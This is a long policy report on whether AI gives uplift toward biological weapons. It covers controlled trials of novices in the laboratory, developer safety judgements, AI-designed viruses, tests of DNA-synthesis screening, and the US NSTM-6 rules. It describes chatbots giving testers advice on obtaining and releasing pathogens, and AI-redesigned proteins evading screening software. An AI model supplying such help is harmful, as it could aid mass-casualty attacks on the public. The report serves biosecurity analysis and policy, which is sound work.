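Amazon's trial set a stricter test for uplift. In biology, 49 people planned with an unreleased model from the start, 45 planned without it, and another 45 planned without it and then used it to revise their plans. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if some measure rose by at least a tenth of its scale, the rise was statistically significant after a correction for the number of measures, and the gain appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Of the four types of weapon, only radiological weapons met these conditions. The conditions protect against false alarms, but they could miss a modest gain.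 On the lowest panel average, experts gave the AI-assisted biology plans a 7% chance of delivering a weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. These percentages are informed guesses, because nobody carried out the plans.

Trained people may gain more from AI than novices do. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Anthropic's 2026 result fits this, and so does the larger gain among OpenAI's experts, though OpenAI's difference could easily be due to chance. If Chan and colleagues are right, a trial that recruits only novices will understate how much AI would help a biology student.

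Experts who test chatbots for AI companies told the New York Times that several widely available chatbots had given them detailed advice on obtaining, modifying and releasing pathogens, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The Stanford microbiologist David Relman said one had answered questions "that I hadn't thought to ask it". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Tests like Relman's can't settle whether such answers would help an attacker, because they have no control group. An expert can recognise a dangerous answer, but a novice might not understand it, or might have found it with a search engine anyway.

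### Questions on a screen

Novices have gained most on tasks they can finish at a computer. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. Scale AI, the data company that ran the study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university researchers, says the AI users outscored trained experts on several tests. A commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, gives the raw scores as about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so even the novices with AI got most answers wrong.

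The models often do even better on their own. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. But a novice needs more than good answers, so these scores don't show that AI is already a great help in the laboratory.

### Novices in the laboratory

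*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. From June to August 2025, the research group Active Site brought 153 people to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

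The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 AI users managed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 others (6.6%). The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it:

(4/77) ÷ (5/76) = 0.79

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that, with only nine successes in total, one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

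The trial was too small because the tasks proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The results for individual tasks are more informative because more people completed them. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, which was a significant difference. AI users also finished this task about six days sooner. Across the four tasks after the first, a larger share of AI users than of the others reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

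Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, knowing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one specified in advance. Still, the AI models of mid-2025 most likely helped a little.

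Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they never had to join the tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because they had only eight weeks and could neither study at home nor ask anyone for help, both of which a determined person could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, was one of the funders and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

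### Bad advice or clumsy hands

The next generation of models could help novices a lot more if they failed because the models misled them, but better models might not change much if they failed because laboratory work takes hands-on practice. To find out why they failed, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. Their study, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, was a joint project of SecureBio and RAND and concentrated on one task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and a method of joining them.

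Of the 77 AI users, 60 asked for materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as asking for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that poor laboratory skills were to blame. But many had also asked for extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used a workable combination of pieces and method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

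If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, but it suggests that wrong advice held the AI group back considerably. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

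SecureBio scientists also question how much protection inexperience gives. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak divide tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words) by how long it takes to learn. Simple manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The laboratory trial partly supports them, because more than half the people without AI succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners. However, few participants completed the full sequence, which is evidence against their argument.

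Current models seem weak at the kind of judgement that takes years to learn. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. They interpreted past results well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to use it. Unlike an expert, a novice probably couldn't supply such hints.

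LabBench had no human users, so it can't show how much a novice would gain. Nobody appears to have published a completed laboratory trial of 2026 models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes such work as at an early stage. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, comparable to that of leading biology benchmarks, but says the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. By the time the results came out, in February 2026, developers had released newer models.

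### What developers conclude about their own models

Developers have to decide on safeguards before anyone can finish such a trial. Anthropic uses two danger levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Anthropic said in its June 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

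Anthropic's conclusion does not contradict the laboratory trial, since a group with trained staff can use advice that a novice could not. The models were also about a year apart. But the conclusion is Anthropic's judgement about its own product, and no published trial has measured how much further such a group gets in a laboratory with AI than without it.

### Viruses designed by AI

Researchers have made working bacterial viruses with Evo and Evo 2, but they did not measure how much AI would help an attacker. *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* (Ozkan, 2026) reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute made nearly 300 of the genomes the models designed. Sixteen of them worked, about one in twenty, and killed *E. coli* more effectively than natural viruses did. The journal *Science* published the results in August 2026.

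How new these viruses are is disputed. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, a blog post by eukaryote (2026), suggests they are not very new. It compares the work to training a language model on many copies of a famous poem, then giving it the opening line and getting the poem back. Chan and colleagues cite research that similarly finds that Evo 2's working viruses stay close to known ones. They add that the safety concern remains, since a close relative of a dangerous virus could also be dangerous.

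The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later trained the model further on 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Recognising a variant is much easier than designing a working human virus, but the experiment shows that leaving out data is a weak safeguard once anyone can download and retrain a model.

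The bacterial viruses came from specialists who knew how to build and test them. The experiment shows what experts can do with a design model, but it had no comparison group of experts working without one.

### Acting before proof

Some people conclude from these results that governments should wait for better evidence. The only large laboratory trial found no significant effect on its main outcome, and Amazon's planning trial found no material uplift in biology. Some scientists also fear that tighter limits on AI in biology could hold back drug discovery, SFist reports. If a government acted on every alarming chatbot transcript, it could do a lot of harm to research without making anyone safer.

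The main argument for acting early is that defences take time to build. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, told the Hindustan Times for *Silicon meets DNA* that nobody knows how fast AI capabilities in biology will advance, but that "the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now". Suppose a new system for detecting outbreaks takes four years to build, a conclusive trial takes two, and models become dangerous in three. Waiting for the trial before starting to build would leave a government exposed for three years instead of one.

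The case for waiting is weaker because the trials are not good at detecting danger. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the Active Site trial would have had a 64% chance of missing the effect. It also tested models that are now out of date. Its result is reassuring about novices in 2025 but provides little evidence about trained biologists or 2026 models.

Hong and colleagues take a position between these two. They argue that policy should change as new trials come in, rather than rest on a fixed verdict about current models. That suits rules a government can tighten or relax quickly, such as how strictly developers must restrict biological questions. It is less suited to slow projects such as a detection system, which a government can't build in the month after a worrying result. A detection system would be useful against natural outbreaks even if AI never helped an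 attacker, so the case for starting it early depends much less on what the next trial finds.

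## Tests of DNA suppliers and their screening software

However much AI helps with planning, an attacker still has to obtain materials. The Institute for Progress field guide compares more than 200 points at which someone could interrupt the making of a biological weapon, from pipettes to safety cabinets. It judges synthetic DNA the most promising, because engineering a pandemic pathogen almost always requires it and because each order shows the supplier who the customer is and what they want, while an order for pipettes reveals much less.

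Some researchers have tested DNA suppliers' screening by placing real orders to see which suppliers would ship. Others have run sequences through the screening software without ordering anything.

### From order to shipment

The customer sends the supplier a written sequence, and software compares it with databases of known genes and organisms. Wheeler, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, describe one free program, the Common Mechanism. It works in three steps:

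1. It compares the order with a database of genes that code for toxins or help organisms cause disease.
2. It searches public databases for the organism with the most similar DNA or proteins, and checks whether that organism is on an official control list.
3. If the closest match is a controlled organism other than a virus, it checks whether the gene has a known harmless function, such as a basic process that every cell needs.

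The program flags anything that matches a controlled virus or toxin. For controlled bacteria, it flags genes involved in disease and clears harmless ones. In *Beyond sequence similarity*, Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) describe screening as a rule-out test, meant to confirm that an order is safe. In practice, they write, it can rule out only known sequences of concern and their close variants.

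A flag should lead to a human review. According to Gammack, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Staff may look up the customer's publications and employer and check lists of people under sanctions. Some sequences also need an export licence. If the supplier is not satisfied, it can refuse the order and report it to the authorities.

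Gammack says these decisions can come down to subjective judgement. The biologist Kevin Esvelt (2024) similarly testified to the US Senate that suppliers don't want to sell harmful DNA to the wrong people, but that nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate.

Record-keeping is the last step. An *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, on the biotechnology news site GEN, asks suppliers to store orders and sequences so that investigators can trace a threat that screening missed.

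False alarms take up much of the reviewers' time. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them is dangerous, and the software wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would have to investigate about 1,000 harmless orders to find the dangerous one. At half an hour each, that would take 500 hours. A reviewer who has cleared several hundred harmless orders in a row may also not look closely at the next.

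Benchtop synthesizers need a different arrangement because the buyer makes the DNA. Wheeler and colleagues report that most manufacturers expect the machine to send each sequence to them or to an online screening service before printing it. If the machine screens sequences itself, no human reviews its results, so the software needs clearer rules about what to block.

### The market and the voluntary consortium

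Estimates of how widely suppliers screen depend heavily on whether they count companies or output. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a global map of more than 700 known suppliers from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), the Geneva organisation that maintains the Common Mechanism. Only 69 of those suppliers, about one in ten, have screening that an outsider can identify. The number that screen is probably higher, since a company can screen without advertising it.

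The Institute for Progress estimates that roughly 200 companies can make DNA as long as a whole gene. Of these, 33% (about 66) are in China, 25% (about 50) in the United States and 11% (about 22) in the EU. These shares don't show how much DNA each place produces. Up to five times as many companies make only shorter pieces.

The industry began to organise after the Guardian, a British newspaper, embarrassed it in 2006 by ordering pathogen DNA and having it delivered to an apartment. In 2009, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. In their announcement, published by Bionity as *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, they claimed to represent about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The consortium had 23 members by 2022, and Wheeler and colleagues list members with headquarters in Austria, China, France, Japan,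 South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The 80% and the one in ten are compatible, because a few large companies that screen could account for most production even if most companies don't screen. But the companies supplied the 80% figure themselves, and many competitors have entered the market since 2009.

Members of the suppliers' consortium agree to check sequences and customers, keep records, and refuse and report suspicious orders. A company must demonstrate its screening to join, but the consortium doesn't require another test afterwards, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a separate American research organisation. In 2024 the suppliers' consortium had no full-time employees and no funding to maintain its database of controlled pathogens, Wheeler and colleagues report. Gammack calls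 the arrangement "largely an honor system".

### Which suppliers shipped

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), including Esvelt, ran the best-known order test in October 2023. Zakaria and colleagues report that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. That means 24 of the 25 other suppliers shipped it too. There is no sign that consortium members did better, though two exceptions are too few for a proper comparison. The researchers also obtained DNA for the toxin ricin, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus*.

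The dispute is about what the shipments prove. The MIT researchers acknowledged that they could not tell which suppliers had missed the dangerous sequences and which had noticed them and shipped anyway. Several consortium members said that they had noticed the sequences, but that each item was legal to sell. Esvelt also told the Senate that anyone could legally buy what his team had bought.

Suppliers need better software if they missed the sequences, but if they noticed them and shipped anyway, the software worked and the remedy is a clearer rule about when to refuse. The test doesn't show how much of the failure came from each cause. It does show that the researchers received the DNA, which matters more to public safety than whether the software flagged the order. The result is three years old, and suppliers have since updated their software.

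EBRC later designed a test that could answer more of these questions. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan to place orders in 2024 and 2025 from different kinds of customer, for sequences with different levels of risk. Varying both helps to show why a supplier refused an order. If a supplier ships a harmless sequence to a customer but refuses to send them a risky one, the sequence probably prompted the refusal. EBRC also set out to study how suppliers followed up.

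The Institute for Progress acknowledges that the MIT test's method was "hotly debated" but says that several unpublished studies confirm its main conclusion. The field guide's team worked with EBRC on one of these studies and reviewed evidence from two others, conducted in 2023 and 2024. The field guide also says that some suppliers who claimed to screen did not do it well enough. In a less formal test, the team ordered a short piece of Ebola virus DNA, and the supplier sent it without asking any questions.

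Only a small group can check the unpublished results. The authors work for Sentinel Bio, which funded the EBRC test and has also funded new screening technology, so they have a professional interest in the problem. But they have a good reason for secrecy, because a list of careless suppliers would help an attacker. Together, the studies make it hard to believe that the MIT result was a fluke, but they don't provide a failure rate that anyone else can verify.

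### Proteins redesigned by AI

A protein redesigned by AI may get past software that looks for similarity to known sequences, because proteins with quite different sequences can have similar shapes and perhaps do the same job.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), a study led from Microsoft, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and ran them through screening software that DNA suppliers use. Thousands got through. The team then developed updated software with industry partners and put it into use. The patched programs still missed a small fraction of the variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. One scientist who commented on the study for the Science Media Centre, a British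 press office, thought the important thing was that researchers had recognised the problem early.

In July 2026 much the same team published a harder test of four screening tools. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, based it on 5,505 sequences of concern, nearly all redesigned by AI, and 1,036 harmless ones. A tool that flagged everything would catch every dangerous sequence and be useless, so they scored the tools with Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes account of both kinds of error:

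MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of dangerous sequences the tool flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of harmless sequences it clears, and FP is the number it flags by mistake. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that flags at random scores about 0.

On a test with 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 harmless sequences, a tool that got 900 of each right would score (900 × 900 − 100 × 100) ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.8. A tool that got only 750 of each right would score 0.5. On one of the more difficult versions of the 2026 test, the four tools scored from about 0.5 to about 0.8.

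Two of the tools did about as well on most of the harder test as on the original sequences. A third missed too many dangerous sequences, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones. Newer versions of the third and fourth did better. Wittmann and colleagues conclude that patched software is effective against the AI design tools in wide use. They add that it would fail against a working protein that bears almost no resemblance to any known one, though they think today's models largely cannot design one.

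The 2026 test included only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four screening tools had caught in the earlier study, so it can't show how the tools handle the ones they missed before. The Institute for Progress dates the design tools behind these sequences to about 2023, and newer design tools might produce sequences that are harder to catch.

Several of the researchers work for companies that make screening software or sell DNA. This gave them access to commercial products and let the makers fix faults quickly, but the industry was also helping to test its own products. The poor scores for two of the tools suggest that the researchers did not hide bad results. They did not publish the sequences, but other scientists can ask IBBIS for access.

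Neither software test involved making a protein. The researchers used computer predictions to pick the variants most likely to work, and a predicted shape doesn't guarantee a working protein. Wittmann and colleagues point to a separate laboratory study that made redesigned versions of a few harmless proteins as stand-ins for toxins. The redesigned proteins did not reliably keep their function, which suggests that many of the variants that got past the software would not have worked either. But a few harmless proteins may be a poor guide to toxins, and even with a low success rate, some designs would work.

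Measuring accuracy is also difficult because experts disagree about which sequences are dangerous. A working group of the suppliers' consortium described this problem in *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* (2024) while building a prototype set of test sequences. If two tools use different definitions, one can flag an order that the other clears, even when both work as intended. A newer industry and research group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk in order to create a common standard. The Institute for Progress says no government has yet issued a detailed enough standard.

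### What a customer check costs

Customer checks cost more than sequence checks because people have done most of the work by hand. Suppliers can run the free sequence-checking software on their own computers, which suits those who have promised to keep customers' sequences private.

In one study, checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and the AI-assisted check was at least as accurate, according to the Institute for Progress. The cost fell to about $0.20 where AI could gather the information without human help. A typical order for gene-length DNA costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders only once, the human check would add between 7% and 20% to the price, and the AI-assisted check less than 2%. Regular customers would spread the cost over many orders.

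Those figures make expense a much weaker excuse for not screening, but they don't show how well the cheaper check works against a customer who lies. Confirming the details of an honest professor with many publications is easy, but it is harder to spot a dishonest customer or to decide about an honest one with few credentials, such as the founder of a new company.

Suppliers could save more by sharing checks. A researcher who orders from three companies now goes through three checks, which cost about $42 in total when people do them. If one trusted organisation issued a credential that every supplier accepted, the researcher would need only one check. That organisation could also combine the information that each supplier now sees separately.

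### Where voluntary screening fails

The screening software seems to be the smallest problem. It can miss proteins redesigned by AI, but its makers have already reduced this weakness, and an attacker wouldn't need a redesigned protein to order from a supplier that doesn't screen. The Institute for Progress therefore considers it more important to get more suppliers to screen than to improve the software.

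A bigger weakness is that some suppliers do not screen at all. Zakaria and colleagues find that these suppliers often do not object to screening. Many work in countries where the government has not asked them to screen, and some lack money or clear guidance. Free software only partly helps a company that has nobody to review flagged orders and no authority to report them to. Competition also gives companies a reason not to screen.

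But greater participation would not have been enough in October 2023, when nearly all the consortium members tested shipped the DNA. Screening can also fail after the software flags an order, if the reviewer clears it or the supplier has no legal reason to refuse it.

Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, their software flags 95% of dangerous orders, and their staff stop half of those. A dangerous order sent to a supplier at random then has a 38% chance of being stopped (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.5). Perfect software would raise this only to 40%, and universal screening to 48%. If staff stopped 90% of flagged orders, the chance would be 68%. These numbers are invented, and the published order tests can't provide real ones because they don't show whether the software missed a sequence or staff ignored a flag.

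Software tests don't show how many suppliers have installed patches to their screening software or what busy staff do when a warning appears. Only repeated test orders to real suppliers can reveal that, and somebody has to be able to act on the results. A private tester can warn a careless supplier or its customers, but can't fine the company or make it stop selling.

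## United States rules on buying and selling synthetic DNA

No American law requires every seller of synthetic DNA to screen its orders. The federal government spent more than a decade advising suppliers to do so, and in 2024 it told the researchers it funds to buy only from suppliers that follow its advice. On 5 November 2026 the White House tightened this funding condition with NSTM-6, the 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (nucleic acids are DNA and RNA). NSTM-6 still binds only those who accept government money. Two bills in Congress would create a legal mandate for everyone in the market.

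### From advice to a funding condition

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology could be misused. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. By the mid-2000s private developers had written screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily.

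The government's first comprehensive advice was the Department of Health and Human Services' *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). The department had published a draft in November 2009 and received 22 responses in 60 days. The final version was voluntary. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, defends the voluntary approach, arguing that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when the technology changes.

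HHS revised its guidance in 2023. The guidance recommends that makers of benchtop synthesizers verify their customers and look for sequences of concern before a machine makes them, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the department's preparedness office.

Voluntary screening guidance did nothing to offset the business a supplier lost by following it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said in an interview carried by the Missouri radio station KBIA that the price of genes kept falling while the cost of screening stayed fairly fixed, and that a suspicious order could take up a lot of a highly paid employee's time. She wanted the government to require all federally funded researchers to buy from companies that followed the guidance, so that screening would win customers.

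The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) adopted this idea in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). The condition also covered US federally funded research abroad, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). Suppliers had to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides (letters of the genetic code) in an order for sequences of concern, but they could choose their own software.

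The framework's weakness was that it relied on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* is a typical example. In a few sentences, the company "self-attests to complying" and promises to update the statement if anything changes. The company may well have screened every order carefully, but a university could not confirm this from the statement.

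President Trump's Executive Order 14292, of 5 May 2025, told agencies to revise or replace the framework. It also directed OSTP to add ways of enforcing it, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Under the old timetable, suppliers would have to start catching sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list, from 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised. The replacement framework, NSTM-6, came out about three weeks after the date, 15 months past the order's deadline.

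### What NSTM-6 requires

The new US DNA screening policy requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers", according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by two specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit. The requirement extends to subrecipients, such as a small college that does part of the work on a university's grant. A company can decline to seek certification and still sell to buyers the policy doesn't cover.

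To qualify, a supplier has to screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more. This low threshold will probably produce more false alarms, because related organisms inherit many identical stretches of DNA, and a supplier may not be able to tell from a short piece whether it comes from a dangerous microbe or a harmless relative. Unrelated sequences of 50 nucleotides almost never match by chance, since there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences of that length.

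The supplier must use a screener (the software or service that checks sequences) that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will write the standards for screening and for verifying customers. It will also maintain the list and the algorithm that determine what counts as a sequence of concern, a disputed judgement that dozens of companies now make themselves. NIST will also red-team the screeners and the suppliers, probing them for weaknesses as an adversary would. Private researchers have already run such tests but had no power to act on the results.

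The 2024 framework asked suppliers to report suspicious orders. Under NSTM-6, the verified screener also reports each flagged order directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while the supplier reports any concern it can't resolve. The authorities therefore have a record of the warning even if a supplier ignores it to save a sale. However, they may have trouble keeping up with the reports. If certified suppliers handled two million orders a year and their software flagged 1% of them, the authorities would receive 20,000 reports, nearly all about harmless work. NIST is responsible for standardising the procedures, and it will need to make the serious reports easy to pick out.

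Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years.

A benchtop synthesizer must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Limited offline use is allowed under conditions that NIST verifies. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines, but the new rule also controls what buyers make with them.

| | HHS guidance (2010, revised 2023) | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 (2026) |
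|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Nobody | Federally funded buyers | Federally funded buyers |
| Evidence that a supplier screens | None required | The supplier's own statement | Certification, a verified screener and NIST tests |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Since 2023, advice to check sequences and customers | Conditions on purchase | Machine must refuse unauthorised jobs |
| Penalties | None | No detailed enforcement scheme | Loss of funding, ineligibility and fraud claims |

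The government is phasing in these duties over 340 days, so the policy takes full effect in October 2027.

### One gene, two buyers

Suppose that in November 2027 a university laboratory with a federal grant wants to buy a 900-nucleotide gene. The gene resembles one for a bacterial toxin, and the laboratory is working on an antidote. Its order would go roughly as follows:

1. The university's purchasing office confirms that the supplier is certified.
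2. The supplier checks that the customer is who she claims to be and works where she says she does.
3. The verified screener notices the resemblance to the toxin gene, flags the order and reports it to the federal authorities.
4. The supplier's staff ask what the gene is for and contact the university's biosafety officer.
5. If the answers satisfy them, they ship the gene and keep the record until at least November 2035. If not, they report the unresolved concern and can turn the order down.

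A start-up funded only by venture capital could order the same gene from the same supplier, but the supplier might not screen the order. Certification requires a supplier to screen "every" order above the threshold, yet NTI finds that a company with both federally funded and private customers doesn't have to screen the private customers' orders. The requirement therefore appears to cover only orders from federally funded buyers.

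The start-up could also use a supplier that never sought certification. That supplier might ship the gene without asking the start-up any questions, and neither company would have broken the policy. If the start-up later took a federal life sciences grant, it would have to switch to certified suppliers.

### Enforcement through grants

NSTM-6 makes compliance part of the government's decision to pay a grant. The False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government, therefore applies. Someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a university can't protect itself by deliberately not asking where its laboratories buy their DNA.

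A court also has to find that the breach was material, meaning that it could have affected the government's decision to pay. The policy helps the government show this by tying compliance to payment, but the US Supreme Court held in 2016 that calling a rule a condition of payment is relevant but not automatically decisive. A laboratory that bought one harmless gene from a company the policy rules out might argue that the government would have paid anyway.

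The government can also cut off funding immediately and bar a violator from federal funding for up to five years. NTI adds that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. If a university receives $200 million a year in federal grants, a five-year ban would cost it $1 billion. Even with a one in 10,000 chance of that ban, the expected loss would be $100,000, far more than a laboratory could save by buying a few genes from a cheaper supplier. The university therefore has a strong reason to block such purchases in its ordering system.

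However, officials may be reluctant to bar a whole university from funding because one student ordered from the wrong website, since hundreds of uninvolved researchers would suffer. If universities expect leniency, the threat will deter them much less. The government might deter careless purchases better with smaller penalties that it applies regularly, keeping exclusion from funding for institutions that conceal violations.

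Whistleblowers could help find them. The False Claims Act lets a private person, such as a laboratory employee, sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. But in September 2026 the Justice Department began requiring its lawyers to consider having such a suit dismissed before they decline to join it, according to Jones Day's *Innovative Insights* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. The department also restored limits on using non-binding agency guidance in court, so grant agencies would be wise to write NIST's standards into the terms of each grant.

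These penalties fall mostly on buyers, even though suppliers do the screening. A supplier that cheats risks losing its federally funded customers. It might also face a fraud claim if it lied about its screening, because the False Claims Act covers people who cause someone else to make a false claim. A supplier with no federally funded customers faces neither risk.

### Private buyers and old machines

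Several scientists welcomed the policy but criticised its scope in interviews with *Science*, according to an article in a Chinese science newspaper (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt, whose team had tested suppliers in 2023, said the policy would make DNA harder to misuse. But he thought the 50-nucleotide threshold still left a gap, and he objected that the rules cover only federally funded researchers. He hopes suppliers will respond by screening all their customers.

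Whether they do may depend on the cost. The invented supplier from the earlier example sells 100,000 orders a year at $100 each, and each order costs it $2 for screening and $95 for everything else. This example assumes that half its orders come from federally funded researchers, and it leaves out any fee for certification.

| Supplier's choice | Annual profit |
|---|---|
| No certification, so no federally funded customers | 50,000 × $5 = $250,000 |
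| Certification, screening only funded orders | 50,000 × $3 + 50,000 × $5 = $400,000 |
| Certification, screening every order | 100,000 × $3 = $300,000 |

Certification clearly pays for itself, but screening private orders too would cost the supplier $100,000 a year. The supplier would do this voluntarily only if separating the two groups of customers cost more, or if it worried about its reputation. If screening cost 20 cents an order, screening the private orders would add only $10,000 a year, and many suppliers would probably find it simpler to screen everyone. Cheaper screening might therefore lead suppliers to screen more private orders than the policy's wording does, since it only "encourages" them to screen all orders.

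A supplier with no federally funded customers gains nothing from certification. NTI notes a complaint in the policy's preamble that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. That competition will continue for sales to customers without federal funding.

Gronvall's main concern about benchtop synthesizers is that the policy applies only to new ones. It encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines or accept them as trade-ins, but doesn't require either. If laboratories retired a tenth of the remaining old machines each year, about half would still be in use after six or seven years. Buy-backs would remove them faster, but someone would have to pay for them, and a person who wanted an uncontrolled machine would be the least likely to hand one in.

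Gronvall also pointed out that scientists can modify an organism's DNA without ordering any, and that American rules don't apply abroad. She would like more spending on vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences that work however a pandemic starts. Screening can be worth its cost even if it blocks only some routes, but the government shouldn't pay for it by cutting those defences.

### NIST's budget and the next president

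NIST has to write standards, verify screeners, test suppliers and organise reporting in less than a year, and NSTM-6 makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubts the money will come. If NIST falls behind, suppliers won't have a verified screener, and the government will have to choose between delaying the rule and leaving funded laboratories with nobody to buy from.

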